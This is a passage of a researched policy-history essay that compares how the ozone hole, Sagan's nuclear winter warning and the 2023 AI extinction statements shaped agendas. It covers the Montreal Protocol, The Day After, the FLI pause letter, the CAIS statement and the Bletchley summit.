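His colleague Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the article on CFC limits, remembered it differently. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that interviews retired American diplomats, he called the discovery of the ozone hole "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". Many later accounts give it a larger role. In their teaching case *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, Goodman and Bogart write that the hole prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with industry and other governments.

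The process began before the ozone hole was reported, so the hole cannot have started it. Governments at Vienna could not agree on controls, but they asked UNEP to hold workshops and reopen talks on a protocol, aiming to finish within two years. This was two months before the British paper reported the hole. They also signed the Protocol two weeks before the first expedition results came out, which suggests that the case for it did not depend on what had caused the hole.

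The paper did not cause an immediate sensation either. Joseph Farman, its lead author, remembered little reaction until NASA produced satellite maps later that year, although Waxman (2019) wrote in *Time* that the paper "rocked the world". The British had published a plain graph from one research station, while NASA's maps showed a dark gap over a whole continent. The *New York Times* printed one of the maps on 7 November 1985. Reagan had sent the Vienna Convention to the Senate on 4 September, writing that governments "might in the future" consider limits on CFCs necessary.

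Fourteen months later his government was proposing to freeze CFC use and then cut it by up to 95 percent. *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations*, a White House memo (Bledsoe, 1987), traces this position to November 1986. The hole is an obvious explanation for the change, but NASA's assessment had also come out in the meantime, CFC production was growing, and the EPA faced the prospect of a court ordering it to regulate. A 1987 State Department memo, held by the National Security Archive, attributes other countries' movement towards the American position mainly to American diplomacy, though the department had reason to credit its own work.

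The written record is mixed. In June 1987, the White House's Domestic Policy Council asked Reagan to settle the American position. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Domestic Policy Council to President Reagan* reproduces the Council's paper, which relies on models that forecast significant ozone loss by 2040 and never mentions Antarctica. This supports Benedick, though less than it seems to. The Americans had kept the Antarctic ozone hole out of the negotiations because a theory about it that later failed could have discredited the rest of their case. Several members of the Council were also attacking the science, so there was good reason to leave the least understood evidence out of a paper written for them.

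Delegates had certainly heard about the ozone hole. UNEP (1986) records that its deputy director spoke of a springtime hole that had been deepening for ten years when opening the first session in Geneva. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international assessment, showed negotiators pictures of it. One delegate later compared the effect to testimony that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it. Papers Past's *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, a New Zealand newspaper report from August 1987, said that scientists' concern, particularly since the hole's discovery, had hastened the protocol. That report and the UNEP speech are stronger evidence than Reinstein's recollection because both date from before anyone knew what had caused the hole.

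The ozone hole probably made delay harder to defend, and it may have contributed to deeper cuts, though nobody can say how much deeper. It did not start the talks, and the official argument was not based on it.

The Antarctic ozone hole only partly fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event. The loss had built up over several years and had injured no one, but the public learned of it suddenly, and maps made it visible. The hole also showed that the lack of measured damage had been a poor guide to the risk. Benedick told the Senate that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled before it had any detectable effect on ozone, and that the ozone then collapsed. Molina and Rowland had written in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacted with solid particles in the stratosphere. Those reactions, on the surfaces of polar clouds, turned out to produce the hole.

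The effect of the Antarctic discovery is much clearer after Montreal. Three months before Hansen's testimony on global warming, the Ozone Trends Panel blamed CFCs for the hole and reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere, where most people live. In September 1988 the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) described as a major change of policy. Governments agreed to a phase-out in London in 1990.

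### What else made agreement possible

Substitutes mattered at every stage. In 1978 they were already available. In June 1986 manufacturers said they might be able to replace CFCs in other uses too, if the price were high enough. Competition would never have produced that price while CFCs stayed cheap, so a company developing substitutes, as DuPont was, stood to gain from limits that applied to everyone. Its British rival, Imperial Chemical Industries, had no substitutes ready and helped shape Europe's opposition to controls.

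Few countries needed to agree at first, because industrial countries made nearly all the world's CFCs and, by Reinstein's account, consumed 90 percent of them. At Geneva in April 1987, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, secured a draft freeze at a meeting attended only by the heads of a few delegations. The remaining deadlock, over whether to limit production or consumption, eased after Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out over dinner that the treaty could limit both. Neither had the authority to suggest this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it.

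American industry had accepted international limits before the formal talks began. Falkner (2005) treats such business support as key to effective environmental agreements. Companies accepted limits partly because Benedick had used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to persuade the sceptical ones that the threat was real (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010). They also feared that Congress or the courts would impose controls on them alone, whereas a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too.

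The risk of skin cancer did the most to settle the argument inside the White House. In May 1987, Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, compared the costs of CFC controls with the deaths they would prevent. It estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly a hundred times the costs (National Security Archive, 2024). A further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives. The projections ran to 2165, so these figures are less precise than they look. Opponents weakened their case by suggesting, according to Benedick, that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. Six days later he approved the automatic second cut, which only the State Department and the EPA had supported.

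### What a campaigner could have timed

Campaigners could not have controlled when the ozone hole was discovered, how many companies produced CFCs, or how quickly chemists developed new refrigerants. They could cite skin cancer from the start, so using that argument was more a matter of emphasis than timing. The Vienna Convention was useful because it was adopted before the hole was reported, but diplomats took years to negotiate it, and its supporters could only have started early and kept going.

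Legal pressure was easier to plan. The Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned for an aerosol ban in the 1970s and later sued the EPA to make it use its powers under the 1977 law. A lawsuit follows a court's timetable regardless of press interest, and this one kept the threat of American-only controls alive while few voters cared about ozone.

Campaigners could also choose when to repeat a demand. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. DuPont's chairman refused in early March, according to NJIT. The Ozone Trends Panel reported later that month, and DuPont announced three weeks after the refusal that it would phase out CFCs.

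## Nuclear winter, 1983–1991

Carl Sagan chose when to issue his warning about nuclear war, whereas the campaigners against CFCs mostly had to time their demands around dates set by others. Sagan was an astronomer whose television series *Cosmos* had made him one of the most famous scientists in America. He and four colleagues had calculated that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet. In the autumn of 1983, they announced this in a Sunday magazine and at a Washington conference that opened on October 31, almost two months before a journal published their paper. Millions of people heard the warning, but it is hard to find a decision that it changed.

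### The claim

Smoke from burning cities is black, so it absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground, which warms the smoky air and cools the land beneath it. Warm smoke rises, and if it gets above the level where rain forms, it can stay there for a long time. Sagan had seen a similar effect on Mars in 1971, when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived during a planet-wide dust storm and measured a surface much colder than usual and dusty air that was warmer. His group first applied the idea to volcanoes, then to the dust that nuclear explosions would raise. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires would add huge quantities of smoke.

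The resulting study is known as TTAPS, from the initials of its authors, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. They ran a one-dimensional model, in effect a single column of air with no winds or oceans, for several dozen possible wars. In the baseline war, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on urban or industrial targets. In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) told readers of *Parade* magazine that land temperatures away from the coasts dropped to −25°C in this case and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. The journal version gave temperatures of −15 to −25°C for many of the large wars, a drop of roughly 28 to 38 degrees from the model's starting average of about 13°C.

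The case that mattered most for policy was a much smaller war of 100 megatons, less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals. TTAPS found that it could produce almost as much cold and darkness as the larger war if all the weapons exploded over cities. Sagan concluded that there was a threshold for such effects. According to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, he wanted the superpowers to cut their combined 17,000 warheads to fewer than 1,000, the most he thought the world could conceivably survive.

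### Which dates Sagan chose

| Date | Event | How the date came about |
|---|---|---|
| 22–26 April 1983 | Almost 100 scientists review the findings in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Planned as a check before the announcement |
| 30 October | *Parade* publishes Sagan's article | Planned with the conference |
| 31 October–1 November | Conference in Washington, with a satellite link to Moscow | Organisers chose Halloween |
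| 20 November | ABC broadcasts *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri | ABC chose a ratings week |
| 23 December | *Science* publishes TTAPS and a companion paper on the biological effects | Followed submission after the April review |
| Winter 1983/84 | *Foreign Affairs* publishes Sagan's policy article | Written while the *Science* papers were in press |

Sagan's team hired a public relations firm, Porter Novelli, to promote the conference, find artists to illustrate the frozen earth and set up the Moscow link (Powell, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, 2023). The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, some of whose scientists were taking part, sent reporters a tip sheet four days before the conference (NCAR, *Aftermath of Nuclear War*, 1983). Estimates of *Parade*'s reach vary widely, from more than 10 million recipients (Smithsonian magazine,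 *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*) to 80 million readers (Powell, 2023).

The film's date was a coincidence. Brandon Stoddard of ABC had the idea in 1979 after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear power plant, and the network first planned to show the film in May 1983. Editing delayed it until November, when networks scheduled special programmes because the month's ratings set their advertising prices. Sagan still made use of the timing by joining the panel that ABC broadcast straight after the film, where he told viewers that a real nuclear war would be worse.

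The White House also knew the date in advance. By 9 November its staff had a plan that included talking points for sympathetic columnists, a briefing document for the press and guidance for military bases. Secretary of State George Shultz was the first guest on ABC after the film, and he said it showed why the United States had a policy of deterrence. Birkland's point about groups that try to contain an issue after a focusing event applies especially strongly here, because a scheduled event gives those groups time to prepare.

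### What the public made of it

About 100 million people watched *The Day After* (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*). Its effect on opinion was small, partly because Americans were already frightened. Pollsters for *Time* asked the same question several times in 1983. In June, 51 percent of respondents said the possibility of nuclear war worried them a lot. The figure was 59 percent in late September, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and 60 percent in December, after *Parade*, the conference and the film.

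In a December poll that Powell cites, 18 percent of respondents named nuclear war as the country's top problem, twice the average for the year, but 52 percent named the economy.

Two studies of the film give different impressions because they measured different things. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) surveyed people by telephone before and after the broadcast on the same night. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change, and the only surprise was a rally effect that helped President Reagan. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) interviewed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. It found that nuclear war had become more salient and that more people intended to do something about it. But respondents were less confident that anything they did would help, and fewer of them wanted to survive a nuclear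 war.

Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed to the controversy around it. The Soviet Union's walkout from talks on missiles in Europe, three days after the broadcast, may also have contributed.

The loss of confidence is understandable given how little campaigners could offer. *Parade* told readers to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and promised to deliver the letters. The peace movement proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, but the Senate had just rejected it. If 1,000 warheads could wreck the climate, as the new research suggested, freezing the arsenals at 17,000 would not reduce the danger. When a member of the ABC audience made much the same objection, Sagan answered that a freeze would be an excellent first step. No bill in Congress proposed the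 cut he wanted, and the arms talks did not include it. In Kingdon's terms, Sagan had redefined the problem, but the only popular proposal was too small to solve it.

### Did it change arms policy?

Nuclear winter reached the official agenda. The National Research Council studied it, Congress required the Defense Department to report on it, and two House subcommittees held a joint hearing in March 1985. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the historian Lawrence Badash writes that the administration's defense officials claimed the arms build-up already under way would prevent nuclear war, and therefore nuclear winter. Sagan had expected his finding to make the case for deep arms cuts, but supporters of deterrence could accept it without changing their policy.

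Later writers have claimed more for the warning. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits Sagan with "changing the debate about whether a nuclear war was winnable". Some officials had talked as if the country could easily survive one. But Reagan had said in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before the *Parade* article, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In February 1985 he mentioned nuclear winter to the *New York Times*, comparing it to a 19th-century volcanic eruption that had left the world without a summer. He apparently believed the warning, but he continued to build missiles.

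The film affected Reagan more visibly. He watched it at Camp David in October, before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. He still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and he wanted faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, which many of the film's admirers opposed.

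Powell repeats a popular story that Reagan later sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying the film had played a part in his arms agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev. Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth, so this story is unreliable, like the one about Senator Wirth's windows.

The best evidence for an effect comes from the Soviet side. Four Soviet scientists spoke to the Washington conference by satellite and said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions, although their work was not fully independent because they had adapted their climate model from an American one. One of them, Evgeny Velikhov, later advised Gorbachev. In an interview in 2000, Gorbachev said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He was speaking long after the events, and he also had strong economic reasons to end the arms race,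 but the scientists could plausibly have influenced his decisions through Velikhov.

The treaties reflect little of Sagan's argument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed one class of weapon. The START treaty of 1991 let each side keep 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, so together they could keep about twelve times Sagan's threshold.

### Telling the public first

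Critics soon attacked the order of the announcements. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) called Sagan the leading "prophet of doom" in a publicity campaign, and a writer for the Independent Institute complained that Sagan had "scooped" his own paper in *Science*. Both also objected to his politics. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist, made a more damaging criticism in *Nature* in 1986, writing that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

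Sagan had sought some scientific review before going public. He told *Parade*'s readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results, and he admitted that the effects might turn out to be more modest. But anyone who hadn't been invited to review the work had to wait almost eight weeks for the full paper, while the conclusion had already reached millions of homes. The danger didn't require him to announce the conclusion eight weeks early, but if he had waited for the paper, he would have missed Halloween and the chance to discuss the finding after *The Day After*.

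Sagan also held himself to two standards. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) began by conceding that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. In *Parade*, he asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that the results would be better than calculated or worse. His question is a good argument for taking an uncertain danger seriously, but it doesn't justify giving the public a figure such as −25°C before other specialists can examine the model behind it.

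Still, waiting for *Science* would not have prevented the later embarrassment, because the journal's referees passed the paper and the important correction came from better models. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, both of NCAR, published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*. (Schneider was the climatologist who later worried about how the public would react to Hansen's testimony.) They used a three-dimensional model in which oceans supplied heat, rain removed some of the smoke and the cooling varied by region, and the result was closer to a "nuclear fall" than a winter. They still expected serious effects, including major crop failures if the war came in spring. But they wrote that the original "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had a vanishingly low probability, and that nuclear winter alone could no longer justify drastic arms cuts.

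Some disagreement had been public from the start. In the week after the conference, *Time* reported that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory thought Sagan might be overstating the effects by a factor of two or three.

### The Kuwait forecast

Forecasts about nuclear war could not be tested without fighting one, but in January 1991 Sagan made a related forecast that was tested within months. Iraq was threatening to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and he warned on television that the smoke could rise into the stratosphere, spread across South Asia and damage harvests there. He compared the possible effects to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused the "year without a summer". Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who debated him, expected the smoke to stay low and wash out within days.

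Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky at noon near the fires and cooled the Gulf by several degrees, but it mostly stayed within a few kilometres of the ground, and South Asia's harvests did not fail. Singer's estimate of the smoke's height was too low, but much closer than Sagan's. Sagan listed his forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

Sagan's defenders point out that hundreds of separate well fires are a poor model of a burning city, where one enormous fire can drive smoke much higher. This is a fair point about the physics, but it's less persuasive as a defence of Sagan, who had himself compared the well fires to nuclear winter.

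### What later models found, and who lost trust

Later research supported the theory more than the Kuwait episode had suggested it would. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 150 million tonnes of smoke from a war between the United States and Russia. In the simulation, the global average temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and was still about 4°C below normal after ten years, whereas TTAPS had expected the cold to last for months. Summer temperatures fell by more than 20°C over large parts of North America and by more than 30°C over much of Eurasia.

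The amount of smoke in such models is an assumption, however, and specialists still disagree about it. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves, for a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot rose high enough to change the climate much. But in 2017 satellites tracked smoke from Canadian forest fires rising from 12 to 23 kilometres as sunlight heated it, so the lifting that did not happen over Kuwait does happen when a fire is strong enough.

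People who worry about crying wolf, including those who warn about AI, usually fear losing the public's trust. There is little sign that Sagan lost it. The phrase "nuclear winter" was already in common use when Thompson and Schneider published, and it remained so despite contrary results. But pollsters apparently never asked whether people trusted him less after Kuwait, so this evidence is indirect.

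Some specialists did lose trust, as Emanuel's article shows. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting Sagan, although many members had resented his fame long before nuclear winter. But scientists took the problem seriously despite their irritation with him. A year after the *Parade* article, the National Research Council had called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and judged the effects about as likely to be worse than its own baseline as to be milder. Research slowed in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and fewer people wanted to fund it. *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era* (Sagan and Turco, 1993) still called for massive cuts in the arsenals.

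## The AI extinction warnings of 2023

Fame helped Carl Sagan warn millions of people about nuclear winter, and in 2014 it helped Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk do the same for AI. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how an AI far more capable than humans could escape their control. Musk recommended it, and Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Thousands of people signed, including many AI researchers, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. But a White House report concluded in October 2016 that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. By 2022 many researchers took the danger seriously,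 though the earlier warnings may not be the reason. *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (dw2, 2023) describes a survey from May and June 2022 in which 36 percent of 327 language-technology researchers found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of all-out nuclear war this century.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

| Date | Event | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT | Anyone with a web browser |
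| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model | Paying users and software developers |
| 22 March | Date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which became public about a week later | AI companies, then governments |
| 29 March | *TIME* publishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development | General readers |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | General readers |
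| 16 May | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies in Washington | Senators |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction | The public and policymakers |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Federal agencies and AI companies |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts a summit at Bletchley Park | Governments and AI companies |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power used for them. The letter's response was "That point is now."

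Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures in the first days, and tens of thousands of people had signed by October. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Two days later, Akhil (2023) explained in the organisers' *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* why the Franck Report and Szilard's petition were relevant again. The atomic scientists had written in secret to a few officials, but the 2023 letter went straight to the press.

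The letter listed measures governments should put in place, including regulators for AI, tracking of large computing facilities, audits and liability for harm. The organisers published fuller policy recommendations on 12 April, after the first wave of publicity. On Kingdon's account, the recommendations should have come before the publicity, though the delay was only two weeks.

Yudkowsky, who had been working on the problem since 2001, thought a six-month pause was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote in an article that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reporter soon raised the article at a White House press briefing.

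Hinton was a different sort of messenger because his research had helped make modern AI possible. He told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, but the news came out in a *New York Times* interview on 1 May. He said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but "I think they soon may be." He also said that at 75 it was time to retire. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) said that warning about AI had become popular among figures as varied as Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, but that warnings from insiders attracted particular attention.

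Two weeks later a Senate subcommittee heard from Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry (Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*). Altman proposed that a new agency license powerful models and that companies test them before release (DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*). Four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But Congress showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping rules, according to Fortune (2023).

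The statement of 30 May was a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the problem to pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion (DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023)). Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not (Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)). Undark noted that a sitting member of Congress also signed.

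The heads of three leading labs could all sign the one-sentence statement because it didn't commit them to anything. The pause letter had made a specific demand of these companies, and none of the three had signed it. Leaving out such demands brought the organisers unusually prominent signatories, but it meant they could not use the statement to tell governments what to do.

### What reporters and the public were already worried about

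In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. A program labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI with "frames", standard descriptions of situations such as someone making a statement or being at risk.

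Frames related to danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of the total, an increase of about a quarter. The share of the "Warning" frame, which the program assigned almost entirely to forms of the word "warn", tripled. Meanwhile, the average number of articles a month grew more than sixfold, from 132 to 842. Readers saw many more alarming sentences about AI mainly because there were many more articles about it.

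The researchers also had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses such as fraud. The share about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent of the later sample, and some of those sentences may have been about extinction.

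Ryazanov and his colleagues make no claim about causes, and the periods they compared would make one hard to establish. The later period ended on 31 May 2023, so it includes ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's interviews and the extinction statement. The tripling of "Warning" is especially hard to interpret because every report that experts had warned about AI would have added to it.

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT's launch, posted from 30 November to 1 February, before any of the letters. It treats the launch as a focusing event, which stretches Birkland's term, since he had harmful events in mind and OpenAI staged this one to impress people. About 31 percent of the tweets were positive, 51 percent neutral and the rest negative. The tone became more critical over time, mostly because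 sceptics joined the discussion, while the early enthusiasts largely kept their views. People whose jobs depended on writing joined later than programmers and were less positive. One burst of anger followed a man's announcement that he had made a children's book with AI. The launch caused alarm without the letters, but much of that alarm was about work and art.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. The number rose sharply from January 2023. Most of the growth in pieces about risk concerned immediate problems such as bias and job losses. Only 11 pieces dealt with long-term risk, a category that included human extinction. One mathematician wrote four of them, and politicians wrote none. The sample is small, but it suggests that extinction warnings could be prominent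 internationally without entering a country's party politics.

Polls suggest that public worry about AI predated the letters. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55 percent of Americans were worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence, up from 44 percent in 2015. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement, it cited a recent poll in which 61 percent thought AI threatened humanity's future. That poll used a different question, so the six-point difference may not reflect a rise in worry.

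The Pew Research Center asked the same question before and after the letters. In December 2022, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and by August 2023 the figure was 52 percent. But the question was about AI in general, and respondents had spent those months reading about cheating students and threatened jobs as well as extinction.

### The product or the warnings?

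ChatGPT accounts for most of the attention. Coverage jumped at the end of November 2022, four months before the pause letter. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 came from people at least as famous as the signatories of 2023, but they had no product to point to that ordinary readers could try. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 could already write fluent paragraphs in 2020, but it did not attract comparable attention, perhaps because the public had no free chatbot through which to use it.

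The warnings seem to have affected which dangers officials discussed. By the summer, presidents and prime ministers were talking about extinction, and in September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence to the European Parliament. If legislators had been reacting only to ChatGPT, they might well have stayed with the concerns Fortune listed on the day of the Senate hearing, which were cheating on homework, the spread of falsehoods, copyright and jobs.

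Some writers had tried to make extinction a respectable subject before the letters. On 18 February, a month before GPT-4's release, a Swedish opinion piece accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. The letters put more people, and more prominent ones, behind the claim. A minister who had dismissed one philosopher's book now had to explain why Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies were all wrong.

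### *Nature*'s objection and Price's reply

The companies' involvement also made people suspicious. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, and an article in The Conversation argued that the licences Altman wanted would protect OpenAI, Google and Microsoft from smaller competitors. Russell told TIME that this argument was "utter nonsense on stilts", and Bengio pointed out that licensing would burden only the companies building the largest models. Hinton was harder to accuse of a commercial motive because he had just left Google.

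Other critics thought the subject itself was a distraction. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford academics, responded to Hinton by urging people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on the harms AI was already causing. In late June, *Nature*'s editors took a similar position in an editorial entitled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called extinction stories fearmongering and suggested that an image of all-powerful AI helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

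The philosopher Huw Price replied within weeks, first with the historian Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023) and then alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023). Both men had held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they had a professional interest in the question. Their argument rests on the safety engineering rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

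Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make its rocket seals fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000. Price puts the rate for commercial aviation at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he thinks even that would be a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone.

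The two sides therefore have unequal burdens of proof. Someone who wants society to take extinction seriously needs to show only that it isn't extremely improbable, while someone who wants to dismiss it needs to show that it is. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be so certain. He considers the objection that this rule would let anyone halt anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome, and answers that leading scientists were giving probabilities that were far from tiny.

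Price is right that the editors had not justified a dismissal. But his answer to the objection depends on trusting the scientists' estimates. Nobody had a record of past AI catastrophes to check these against, and some equally qualified researchers thought they were baseless. His rule also doesn't settle how much attention extinction should get compared with biased or fraudulent uses of AI. He thinks regulators should deal with both, but neither he nor *Nature* tested whether talk of one crowds out the other.

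### Why Britain moved first

China and the European Union were ahead of Britain on ordinary AI regulation, but Rishi Sunak's government moved faster than any other on extreme risks. It had several advantages before the first letter appeared.

The National AI Strategy of September 2021 had already said that the British government took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broadly human abilities or better that pursued goals its makers hadn't intended. Britain also had research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, and DeepMind was based in London. Kingdon's term "softening up" describes this fairly well.

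The government also had an organisation it could redirect. On 24 April 2023 it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, at first largely to build up British capabilities and encourage safe use. Eleven days earlier, the investor Ian Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging governments to slow the race to "God-like AI". Sunak made him the taskforce's chairman in June. Under Hogarth, the taskforce hired researchers to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, for dangerous abilities.

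Sunak also met the company heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May, and the official summary listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. This was six days before the extinction statement, so his interest cannot have begun with it. The statement did give him a reason to speak publicly, and the day after it appeared he assured people that the government was looking at the issue carefully. On 7 June, while visiting Washington, he announced an international summit on AI safety. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired a government research agency, and the former diplomat Jonathan Black prepared the summit.

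None of these steps needed a new law. The government had proposed no new regulator in its March paper on AI regulation, and Sunak could host a summit without reopening that decision. The summit also offered Britain a leading international role after Brexit, which probably appealed to him whatever he thought about the risk of extinction.

Sunak chose to take advice from the people who were most worried about AI, although British experts were divided. In July, a group of mostly British signatories said in an open letter that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity", and that Britain could lead the way by setting professional and technical standards (Fortune (2023)).

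### What governments had decided by the end of 2023

In late October, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 21 other experts published a paper with detailed proposals, including licences for exceptionally capable models and a rule that large companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. According to TIME, the proposals closely matched the most popular options in a survey of experts that May. Russell explained that governments now accepted the risks were real and were asking "What is to be done?" Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who hadn't signed either of the earlier statements, signed the paper because he found its tone more optimistic.

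By then, 15 AI developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which a critic in Scientific American called toothless. Biden's executive order went further by requiring companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. It also directed agencies to address present harms such as discrimination. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which an AI goes rogue. Reagan had watched *The Day After* there forty years earlier. Congress passed no comparable law, so a later president could cancel the order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

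At the Bletchley summit in Britain, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models, and Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, the United States announced one of its own, and South Korea and France agreed to hold further summits.

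EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December, with extra duties for general-purpose models that posed "systemic" risks. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so the warnings didn't prompt it. The rules for general-purpose models were added later, and ChatGPT is the most likely reason lawmakers gave them so much attention.

In China, binding rules for AI chatbots came into force in August. They built on earlier Chinese regulations, and there is little reason to credit the Western letters for them.

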